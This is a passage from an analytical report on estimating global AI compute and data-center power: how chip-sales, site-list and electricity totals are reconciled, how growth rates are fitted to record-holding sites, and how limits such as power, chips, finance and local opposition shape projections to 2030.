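A difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap. The IEA found that electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. The chip calculation for 2024, at 70% of capacity, gives about 35 TWh. The IEA's figure is therefore higher by about 70 TWh in 2024 and 50 TWh in 2025. The gap didn't grow even though the chips' own use roughly tripled, which suggests that the IEA's category includes other equipment. This equipment probably includes AI chips sold before 2022, which Epoch AI's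 table leaves out, and ordinary servers in the same buildings. The IEA hasn't published enough detail to confirm this.

The two estimates also aren't fully independent. The key input to the IEA's model is industry projections of server shipments, so it too is based partly on hardware sales. If the industry overstated its shipments, both estimates could be too high.

S&P Global puts the electricity use of all data centers in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% more than the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes up to two thirds of the 303 TWh difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA doesn't. The rest probably comes from differences in method, because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how much of it operators use.

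Even so, the electricity total puts a useful upper limit on AI capacity. If data centers run at an average of 70% of capacity, 485 TWh corresponds to about 79 GW of facility power worldwide, including data centers that do no AI work. An estimate of 100 GW of AI data centers running in 2025 would therefore be hard to reconcile with the electricity total.

Utilities and grid operators can meter the electricity a data center uses, which is more direct than modeling it. Their data is best for local questions. Data centers use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than 20% in Ireland, according to Our World in Data. But meter readings don't show how much of that electricity goes to GPUs rather than web servers. Connection capacity is a poor substitute for metered use because data centers often request larger connections than they need at first and fill them gradually, according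 to the IEA.

### Chips that go missing between the totals

Some chips appear in one total but not in another, and some appear in the wrong country.

Chips waiting for installation are the largest group. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes a quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two quarters. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives the finished machines, so the lag between sale and operation is longer than the installation time.

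The uncertainty about the lag also affects the estimate of how much the site list covers. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the average of the eight sites compared earlier, the 96 sites would have about 15 million H100e. That is about 38% of the running total if the lag is one quarter and about 48% if it is two quarters.

Retired chips matter much less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its total, and it assumes chips last three to six years. Its sales table lists 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 together. Scrapping all of them would cut the total of 20 million at the end of 2025 by 8%, and the 40 million in September 2026 by 4%. The effect on power would be larger because older chips are less efficient. The 2022 and 2023 chips account for 1.4 GW of the 12 GW of chips at the end of 2025, or 12%.

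Epoch AI's chip total also leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Cerebras, Groq and Intel, but Epoch AI doesn't think including them would change the total much.

Smuggling distorts national totals but not the world total, since Nvidia's accounts include a chip wherever it ends up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China and cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into the country in 2024. That is about 2% of the compute sold worldwide that year. But Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip it was allowed to sell in China, together provided only about 325,000 H100e in 2024, so the smuggled chips would have added almost a third if they were all H100s. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips China would need to come close to the large American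 companies.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US export rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware that enters China, so it doesn't include this rented compute. A forecaster estimating the compute Chinese developers can use, rather than the compute located in China, has to add it separately.

### Which total to use

Chip sales are the best starting point for estimating the world's AI compute. They include chips at small and secret sites, and Nvidia's figures support the largest part of the estimate. The main adjustment is for chips that aren't running yet. A total of 40 million H100e could still be wrong by perhaps a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

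Forecasters can't use chip sales to estimate how large a training run one company could do, because sales don't show where the chips are. They need the site list for that, and it is also the only one of the three that shows what companies are building. The list also helps check the lag. If manufacturers report rising sales while few new buildings open, chips are probably piling up in warehouses or going to sites that nobody has found.

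Electricity estimates are the right choice for questions about power plants, grid capacity or emissions, because those questions depend on how much electricity data centers consume and not much on which chips they have.

Using data-center electricity to compare countries can understate the gap in their AI compute. In 2024 the United States used 45% of the world's data-center electricity and China used 25%, according to the IEA, a ratio of less than two to one. But Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one.

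## Measuring how fast capacity has grown

Adding up sites or chips gives the capacity at one date. Forecasters also need to know how fast it grows, and published answers range from a doubling every seven months to one every 13. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure:

| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute at the largest site | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
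| IT power at the largest site | August 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Compute of the ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power of the ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter worldwide | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Data-center capacity that US developers start building | latest 12 months against the 12 before | 2× | 12 months |

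### Fitting a rate to a list of records

The first two rows come from lists of record holders. An analyst makes such a list by sorting every known increase in a site's capacity by date and keeping only entries larger than all earlier ones. Epoch AI did this for power in September 2026 with 308 dated entries from 86 sites, and six of those entries were records set since mid-2024.

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a logarithm that rises in a straight line. The analyst therefore fits a line to the logarithms of the records:

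log₂(capacity) = a + b × (time in years)

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12 ÷ b months and the yearly growth factor is 2^b. For the six power records, b is about 1.19, which gives a doubling time of 10 months and a yearly growth factor of 2.3.

Using only the first and last records is quicker but less reliable. The record rose from 237 MW at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, which is two doublings in 22 months, or one every 11 months. The fitted line is a little steeper because it starts lower, at about 207 MW.

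### 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues measured growth over a longer period with a different method. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted the trend to the 57 systems, out of about 500, that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Using the top ten makes the result less dependent on any one machine, but the trend describes the leading group rather than the largest system.

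Performance grew 2.5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4–2.7×. The growth can be split in two ways:

- The number of chips grew 1.6× a year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6×, which multiply to about 2.5×.
- Power grew 1.9× a year and performance per watt 1.34×, which also multiply to about 2.5×.

Together these figures imply that power per chip rose about 1.2× a year, so chip counts alone would have understated the growth in power. Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips generally (1.38× a year), probably because the leading systems use the newest chips.

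The estimated growth rate depends on where the series starts. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 GPUs. In March 2025 it was Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Fifty-fold growth in a little over six years is only 1.9× a year, well below the fitted 2.5×, because Summit was far ahead of most other systems of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other large systems from 2017 and 2018 above their trend. They left 2017 and 2018 out of the fit because they had too little data, and they expect that including those years would have lowered the estimated growth in chip numbers.

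The largest early systems were mostly used for scientific research, not large training runs. Government and university systems grew 1.9× a year, while company systems grew 2.7×. The company trend is more relevant for forecasting AI training.

### Record holders since August 2024

Epoch AI's newer series start in mid-2024, when the first sites of the AI investment boom opened and its coverage became dense enough to identify record holders. It published the compute series in June 2026 and the power series in September. The table combines them and adds the records set since then:

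| Date | Site | Compute | IT power | Record in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 H100e | 237 MW | both |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e | 139 MW | compute |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100e | 278 MW | both |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 H100e | 398 MW | both |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 H100e | 321 MW | compute |
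| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 H100e | 626 MW | both |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 H100e | 339 MW | compute |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 H100e | 910 MW | both |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 H100e | 493 MW | compute |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | both |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 818,000 H100e | 1,037 MW | power |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW | both |

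Epoch AI fitted the compute trend to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3× a year. Adding the two Colossus 2 records raises this to about 3.4×, still a doubling every seven months. Adding the October and November records slows the power trend a little, to a doubling every 11 months.

The two Prometheus records are probably wrong. Epoch AI put the site at 770,000 H100e on 676 MW by late November, so it can't have had 760,000 on 493 MW in May unless the chips added in between contributed almost nothing. If Prometheus had 1,210 H100e per megawatt, as GB200 racks do, it had about 410,000 H100e in February and 600,000 in May, both less than New Carlisle already had. Removing the two records changes the compute trend only from 3.4× to 3.5×, because other records come before and after them.

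### How fragile the fitted rates are

Other changes matter much more, especially for power, where the fit has only six points. Repeating it on Epoch AI's power data with one thing changed at a time gives these results:

| Version of the power series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's six records | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Starting in February 2025 | 2.6× | 9 months |
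| Without Google Papillion | 3.0× | 7.5 months |
| Google's neighboring sites merged | 1.7× | 16 months |

Starting the series with Colossus 1 in February 2025 removes only one record, Papillion, but shortens the doubling time by more than a month. Papillion's 237 MW was so large for its time that the record rose only 17% in the next six months.

If Epoch AI had never found Papillion, three smaller sites would have held the record in the autumn of 2024, with 139, 147 and 180 MW, and the trend line would start lower and rise faster. Missing a large early site therefore makes growth look faster than it was, and missing a large recent one makes it look slower. Google publishes little about its TPU sites, so Epoch AI could plausibly have missed a large one. Epoch AI thinks its compute series probably lacks at least one record holder, most likely outside the United States.

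**Definition of a site.** According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis groups Google's campuses around Omaha into one cluster and those around Columbus, Ohio, into another, and ranks them as its top two sites. Epoch AI lists the campuses separately. Its figures for Papillion, Omaha and Council Bluffs add up to 316 MW in August 2024 and 474 MW by that November, more than any single site had until December 2025. Counting these campuses as one site raises the starting point, so the record for the largest site's capacity takes 16 months to double.

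Neither definition establishes whether the campuses can train one model together, but Epoch AI's has the advantage of being consistent across companies.

**Errors in each estimate.** Epoch AI randomly varied the six records and refitted the line 10,000 times. The variations reflected its usual error factor of 1.4 for power and an error of up to six months in 80% of start dates. The middle 90% of the results ran from 1.5× to 2.9× a year, or doubling times of about 20 to 8 months. A similar test of the compute trend gave 2.3× to 5.1× a year, or about 10 to 5 months.

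The two tests differ only in how Epoch AI chose the record holders. In the compute test, it picked them again after each random change. In the power test, it kept the same six, because picking again favors sites whose estimates happen to have gone up. The real series has the same bias. Each record holder is the largest of many uncertain estimates, so its capacity is more likely to be an overestimate than the figure for an average site. This raises the whole line, and also steepens it if the number of large sites grows over time, since more candidates mean more chances of a large error.

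Errors in dates have the opposite effect. They scatter the points along the time axis, which flattens a fitted line, so the simulated power trends were slower than 2.3× on average.

Totals published at different times are an even worse basis for a growth rate. In November 2025, Epoch AI reported about 2.5 million H100e at the 13 US sites it then tracked. By September 2026, its list had grown to 86 sites. Globaia (2026), a group that makes data visualizations, used the longer list to calculate monthly totals of 5.8 million H100e for November 2025 and 13.9 million for September 2026. Compute at the listed sites therefore grew 2.4-fold in ten months. Comparing Globaia's September total with Epoch's published November total would instead give more than fivefold growth, mostly because Epoch had found more sites. Globaia's method adds to the gap, because it spreads each increase in capacity over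 the months before it instead of counting it when a building opens.

### Separating compute growth from power growth

A site's compute is its IT power times its compute per megawatt, so the growth factors multiply. Compute at the largest site grew 3.3× a year and power grew 2.3×, so compute per megawatt grew 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4× a year, mostly because of better chips.

Someone who uses the growth of power as a stand-in for the growth of compute leaves out this factor, and the error compounds:

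| Time elapsed | Power has grown | Compute has grown | Compute underestimated by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.3× | 3.3× | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 5.3× | 10.8× | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 12× | 35× | 2.9 |

Someone who expects electricity demand to grow as fast as compute will make an equally large error in the opposite direction, overestimating demand at the largest site by a factor of almost three after three years.

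After one year, the error from ignoring efficiency is about as large as the uncertainty in a single power estimate. After three years, it is clearly larger, so a forecaster looking back over several years has to correct for efficiency, even if only roughly.

The 1.4× is rough because it is the ratio of two uncertain trends, and the record-holding sites aren't always the same in both. Comparing individual sites gives a wide range. Papillion had about 340 H100e per megawatt in August 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,180 in November 2026, which is a gain of 1.7× a year. But Colossus 1 already had 720 in September 2024, and starting from there gives only 1.25× a year. Papillion's older TPUs make the gain look larger than it was for a buyer of Nvidia's chips. Pilz and colleagues' estimate of 1.34× a year for 2019 to 2025 falls between these rates, although it counts 16-bit operations and the newer series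 counts 8-bit ones.

For all sites together, the improvement is slower, since older chips stay in use. The monthly totals from Globaia show this:

| | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 1.7 million H100e | 4.6 million H100e | 13.9 million H100e |
| IT power | 2.4 GW | 5.3 GW | 13.3 GW |
| H100e per MW | 730 | 870 | 1,050 |

Over the two years, power grew 5.5-fold and compute 8-fold, so using power growth as a proxy would have underestimated compute growth by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for the largest site. The efficiency correction should be about 1.2× a year for a national or worldwide stock of chips and about 1.4× a year for the largest site. For a single new building, the type of chip matters more than either trend.

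The totals in this table probably grew faster than AI capacity as a whole, because Epoch AI's list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

### Growth in the world's chips

Chip sales give a growth rate without the need to find data-center sites. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by H100 sales.

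The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of an earlier Epoch AI estimate, gives 3.3× a year (90% confidence interval 2.7–4.1×) since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Over three years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies compute by 36, compared with 16 for growth of 2.5× a year. The slower rate describes recent years better, since a one-time jump from a small base won't happen again.

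The older estimate of worldwide growth happens to match the record for the largest site, at 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. But the largest site has recently grown faster than the total. Its share of all compute sold worldwide to date rose from under 2% in September 2024 (Colossus 1) to more than 3% in late 2026 (Colossus 2).

Forecasters often want the total, but sales measure what is added. If sales grow by a constant factor each year for long enough, the total eventually grows by the same factor, because recent sales make up most of it. The total grew 2.6× in the year to late 2026, close to the 2.5× for sales.

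Sales growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't consider the slowdown statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin, and its accounts up to July 2026 didn't include any Rubin sales.

### Construction and leasing

Construction data show growth earlier than chip data do, but they cover every kind of data center and usually measure facility power. Cleanview (2026) started tracking US construction by satellite in November 2026, counting a building from the month its foundation and steel go in. It found 65 GW operating and 58 GW under construction.

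| Period | Capacity started | Buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | about 5 GW | |
| April–June 2026 | 11.7 GW | 96 |
| July–September 2026 | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 GW | |

Developers started building 38 GW in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. Quarterly figures are much noisier. Starts were 2.3 times their year-earlier level in the second quarter of 2026 but only 1.55 times in the third. They fell 28% between the two quarters because developers started fewer buildings, while the average building stayed about the same size (122 MW, then 129 MW).

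The October rebound in construction starts depended heavily on three projects: 720 MW in West Virginia for Anthropic, 461 MW in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, and 450 MW at Abilene for Microsoft. Together they made up 35% of the month's total. If work on them had begun in September, third-quarter starts would have totaled 10 GW, and the drop from the spring would have been 14%. With projects this large, a delay of a few weeks can look like a change in the trend, so 12-month totals are safer.

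Cleanview's counts of operating capacity are misleading as a measure of growth. The company reported 31 GW in June 2026 and 65 GW in November, but 34 GW of new capacity can't have opened in those five months, because developers started building only about 57 GW in the last two years and 58 GW is still under construction. The November count must include many existing buildings that the June count left out.

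New data center proposals leveled off in the first half of 2026, while construction starts kept rising in the spring. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the power of proposed data centers above 100 MW doubled between 2024 and 2025. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that proposals in the first half of 2026 were running at about the 2025 level. Uptime expects operators to use only about a quarter of the proposed power, so a doubling in proposals is weak evidence of a doubling in computers.

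Leases are closer to a commitment than proposals are. DatacenterHawk, a market-research firm, counted a record 18 GW leased in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the capacity that US developers started building that quarter. A few large deals can dominate such a total. If it includes the 10 GW that OpenAI leased from SB Energy in August, that one deal accounts for more than half of the capacity leased.

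### The size of single deals

The largest deals have grown even faster than the largest sites, at least in their stated size. The table lists selected deals whose parties have given a size. The status of the Ellendale and Barber Lake sites comes from Epoch AI's data.

| Year | Deal | Size | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Largest lease of the year, according to DuPont Fabros' founder | 3.5 MW | Historical |
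| 2016 | Lease by the same customer | 35 MW | Historical |
| 2025 | CoreWeave from Applied Digital, Ellendale, North Dakota | 250 MW | 68 MW operating at the site by mid-2026 |
| 2025 | Fluidstack from Cipher Mining, Barber Lake | 168 MW | Expected to start at the end of December |
| 2025 | CoreWeave from Galaxy, Helios | 526 MW of IT power | 133 MW delivered |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle, several US sites | 4,500 MW | First racks at Shackelford due within weeks |
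| 2026 | Anthropic from SpaceX, all of Colossus 1 | over 300 MW | Operating |
| 2026 | TensorWave from Fermi, Project Matador | up to 650 MW | Lapsed |
| 2026 | OpenAI from SB Energy, one campus | 10,000 MW | Leased, not operating |

From 2001 to 2016, the size of a large lease doubled about every four and a half years. From the 35 MW lease of 2016 to the 526 MW lease at Helios, it doubled about every two years and four months. OpenAI's 10 GW lease is another 19-fold increase in a year, but the deals aren't comparable. Helios is a lease of IT power with a delivery schedule, while the 10 GW is the planned size of a whole campus. That is more than four times the size of the largest site on Epoch AI's November list of planned data centers, which includes only projects where construction has started.

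The SpaceX contract is one of the smaller recent deals in the table, but it gave Anthropic more working compute in 2026 than any larger deal gave its customer, because the building was already full of chips. The dates when sites start operating therefore track growth in compute better than deal sizes do.

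## Projecting capacity: drivers, limits and past projections

A forecaster who extends a past growth rate assumes that whatever produced it will continue. So far, the growth has come from demand for training and running models, developers' ability to pay for compute, and hyperscalers' investment. Political opposition, construction time, financing limits, and shortages of power or chips could slow it.

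### What drives the growth

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4–6×. Compute at the largest site has grown 3.3× a year. Training compute could grow faster than site compute for years because the largest sites had far more compute than any run needed, but training GPT-6 Astra used most of that spare capacity. To sustain 5× annual growth, developers now have to build larger sites faster, train for longer or connect several sites.

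Demand for inference grows as people move from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI calculates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. An agent such as Claude Code reads longer inputs, does more computing to reason about them and writes longer outputs, so it uses substantially more energy than a chatbot.

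Developers pay for compute with revenue from customers and money from investors. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier. Rents suggest what buyers expect to earn from the chips. Google's contract with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, comes to about $100,000 per GPU a year. A company paying that rent has to earn more than that from each GPU's output to make a profit.

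Those rents are high compared with the cost of building. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion when it had about 440,000 GPUs, or roughly $81,000 per GPU. If Google's GPUs are the same kind, its rent would cover that cost in about ten months, not counting electricity and staff. Owners have a strong reason to build while rents stay near that level, but rents set during a shortage can fall quickly once supply catches up.

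Most of the money for construction comes from the hyperscalers. The four largest expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to the *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) from LandGate, a company that sells data on land and power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so that sum would pay for about 24 GW if all of it went to AI sites, though some goes to other things. The world's AI chips needed about 20 GW more facility power in September 2026 than at the end of 2025, so the spending plans are in line with recent growth.

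### Power

A limit binds if easing it would soon let companies run more compute. Power binds in at least some places, most clearly at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where many of the chips are in weatherproof tents near gas-fired power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 that showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents beside the first plant, but not on the other two. About 69% of the plant's 200 MW of turbines were running.

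Farther north, another twelve tents looked finished but were waiting for their power plants. Epoch AI's projections imply that these twelve will have about 310 MW of IT power, two thirds as much as the whole site had running at the time. Epoch AI expected six of them to start by the end of November and the other six only in mid-2028, when a third plant should open. The video doesn't show whether Meta had already put chips in the tents.

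According to Huq, designing, permitting and building a data center in the United States typically takes two to three years, while developing a power plant often takes five years or more. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) identifies permitting delays, slow grid connections and too few transmission lines as obstacles. In PJM's July 2026 auction, the capacity that power plants committed for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of the grid operator's reliability requirement, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), a map that uses Epoch AI's data. The shortfall is about 5% of the requirement.

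Utilities also keep raising their forecasts. Crosier and colleagues note that the 33 GW of new data-center demand ERCOT forecasts by 2031 equals 36% of Texas's record peak demand. The Electric Power Research Institute's latest estimates of data-center demand are about 60% higher than its estimates from two years earlier, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

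Developers respond by generating their own power. The Belfer Center describes companies that delay projects, buy electricity directly from private producers or install many small, inefficient gas generators. SpaceXAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Developers that generate power on site avoid waiting for a grid connection but must wait for turbines and permits instead. That wait can be short, as at Colossus 2, or long, as at Prometheus.

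At some sites, power arrives before the buildings are finished. At Abilene in late July 2026, the large substation looked complete while crews were still fitting out four buildings.

### Chips and memory

Two years ago, chip supply limited AI compute more than data-center space did. In the SemiAnalysis article *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) estimated that the world's AI compute was growing 50–60% a quarter. Limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory, and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, kept it from growing faster. Patel and his colleagues expected chip production to improve during 2024 and a shortage of data-center space to follow.

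Chip supply still has to grow quickly to sustain the current trend. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the US policy institute CSIS, gives a range of 30–100% for growth in GPU supply. The top of the range assumes no problems at any stage from chip fabrication to packaging. If the range refers to the number of GPUs made each year, and each year's new GPUs are about 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's, compute would grow 1.8–2.8× a year. The recent rate of 2.5× is near the top of that range, so even a modest problem at one stage could slow growth.

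There is little direct evidence that chips are the tightest limit in the United States today. High rents show that installed compute is scarce, but a shortage of powered buildings would raise rents too. One hint is a reader's unsourced claim, in a comment on Cleanview's November analysis, that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory over several years. If the claim is correct, Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce enough to be worth reserving years ahead.

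In China, it is much clearer that chip supply limits capacity. Huawei's Horinger site has power and finished buildings, but about a quarter of its racks are probably empty.

### Construction time

In November 2025, Epoch AI concluded that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. It measured the time from the first visible land clearing to the earliest date on which a site's facility power reached 1 GW, and found a range of 1 to 3.6 years. Several of those end dates were still in the future. Using Epoch AI's current estimates of IT power and the peak PUE it assumes for each site, the times are:

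| Site | Land clearing began | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | November 2026 (estimated) | 2.4 years |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | April 2027 (projected) | 5.0 years |

Only Colossus 2 took less than two years, and SpaceXAI started there with an existing building. Prometheus is slow partly because Meta began it as an ordinary data center and later added tents and leased buildings. The dates are also rough, because Epoch AI learns that a site has passed 1 GW only when a new image or permit appears, and by then the site may already be well above it.

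Construction time limits what can open in the next year and a half. A company that wants a new gigawatt site by May 2028 and builds as fast as Amazon did at New Carlisle would need to have started by April 2026. At the speed of Colossus 2, it could start as late as about January 2027.

### Finance

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw down their reserves to keep building at the same pace. US investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026. Three more doublings would bring it to about 11%.

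Financing doesn't yet seem to limit capacity growth. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its compute and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Oracle has finished raising the money for its OpenAI sites. Hispa also writes that capital no longer holds projects back. He thinks grid connections and sites now matter most, though LandGate sells data on both.

Kiplinger puts the cost of OpenAI's planned sites in New Mexico and in Shackelford County, Texas, at about $60 billion each. If AI revenue disappoints, lenders' willingness to finance such sites could become the main limit on capacity within a year or two, even if there are enough power and chips.

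### Local and state opposition

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. The share who told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. In nine states, the current or incoming governor has paused data-center construction or pledged to do so. These states have 41% of the country's planned capacity, according to Cleanview. Hispa counts more than 400 measures to pause construction, in 42 states.

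Some projects have already stalled. Lawsuits and fierce opposition have held up the Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah. Its backers plan for it to use 1.5 GW at first and possibly 9 GW later, at which point it would use more electricity than the rest of the state. But the map at AIAIAI.FYI lists only eight projects as contested, blocked or cancelled, compared with 96 operating or under construction.

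Cleanview expects most of the pledges to affect projects that haven't broken ground. Construction starts fell in the quarter before the November elections but recovered in October, so national totals don't yet show an effect. If the pauses last, construction starts would fall first, and openings would fall one to three years later.

### Extending the trend

The simplest projection takes the current record and assumes a constant doubling time:

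future capacity = current capacity × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

New Carlisle held the record in early November 2026 with 1,037 MW of IT power. With a doubling time of 10 months, the largest site 18 months later, in May 2028, would have:

1,037 MW × 2^(18 ÷ 10) = 3,600 MW

The starting point matters almost as much as the rate. Starting from Colossus 2, which had 1,246 MW by late November, gives 4.3 GW. Epoch AI's fitted line, which uses all six records up to June, reaches about 4.6 GW in May 2028, with a 90% prediction interval from about 2.6 GW to 8.1 GW.

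### Adding up known projects

The other method is to list the sites that companies are already building and estimate when each will open. The table compares the sites that should set power records with the fitted line:

| Expected | Site | Planned IT power | Trend line | Share of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,710 MW | 90% |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 3,430 MW | 48% |
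| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 4,080 MW | 47% |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 4,640 MW | 49% |

The largest planned site is therefore about half as large as the trend line predicts, and 1.3 GW smaller than the simple projection of 3.6 GW. Epoch AI also fitted a line whose slope could change between the past records and the planned ones. This line fitted better than one with a constant slope, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility, and its later part showed growth of 1.5× a year, a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because it comes from five sites that haven't reached their planned size.

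One explanation for the gap is that the list is incomplete. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started, so projects that begin in 2027 are missing. Owners also expand sites faster than Epoch AI expects. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e until the second half of 2027. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e, and Epoch AI projects 1.8 million in February 2027. Meta has also expanded its plan for Hyperion to 5 GW, three times the capacity Epoch AI projects for 2028.

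The other explanation is a real slowdown at the largest sites. To reach 3.6 GW by May 2028, a company would have to add 1.3 GW to the largest plan on the list within 18 months. That is more than Colossus 2, the fastest project so far, gained in its first 21 months. Power shortages make such an expansion harder.

A slowdown at the largest sites wouldn't necessarily slow growth in total capacity, because companies can spread their chips over more sites. US construction starts are still rising from year to year.

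Compute growth at the largest site should also slow less than power growth. Epoch AI's June estimate for Hyperion in January 2028 is 3.7 million H100e, about 70% of the trend value for compute, while its power is only 48% of the trend value for power. The difference comes from newer chips, so projecting compute from power alone would overstate the slowdown.

Projections made by adding up projects can also show fast growth if they include plans far in the future. Stargate's US sites should exceed 9 GW of facility power by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and its Abilene site had about 1.15 GW in November 2026. If OpenAI and its partners meet that goal at the end of 2029, the program's capacity will have doubled about every 12 or 13 months since November 2026.

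### Why 2030 projections differ so much

Small differences in the doubling time matter more the further ahead a forecast goes. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months for the doubling time. The table starts from 1,037 MW in November 2026 and also includes the 20-month doubling time implied by the planned sites. The cost column assumes today's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene.

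| Doubling time | May 2028 | November 2030 | Cost of the 2030 site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 4.9 GW | 66 GW | $2.5 trillion |
| 10 months | 3.6 GW | 29 GW | $1.1 trillion |
| 13 months | 2.7 GW | 13 GW | $510 billion |
| 20 months | 1.9 GW | 5.5 GW | $210 billion |

The 10- and 13-month projections differ by a factor of 1.3 in 2028 and 2.2 in 2030. The 29 GW site is also implausible because it would cost about 1.5 times the four largest hyperscalers' total planned investment for 2026. Even at a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need 35 GW, more than New York State's peak demand. The 13 GW site would be larger than the 10 GW campus that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy. Growth at a single site will probably slow before 2030, even if total capacity keeps growing at the same pace.

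Project lists fail at this distance in the opposite direction. Kiplinger ranks the largest sites of 2030 from Epoch AI's data:

| Site | Projected compute in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million H100e |
| Stargate Shackelford | 4.6 million H100e |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 million H100e |
| Meta Hyperion | 4.1 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.7 million H100e |

The largest data center on the list has 3.5 times the compute of Colossus 2 in November 2026. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 57 million H100e by the start of 2030, more than the combined compute of all the AI chips sold worldwide so far. That figure is too high because extrapolating the trend leaves out every limit on growth. The list probably gives too low a figure, since companies haven't yet started most of the data centers that will open in 2029.

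### Epoch AI's forecasts of November 2025

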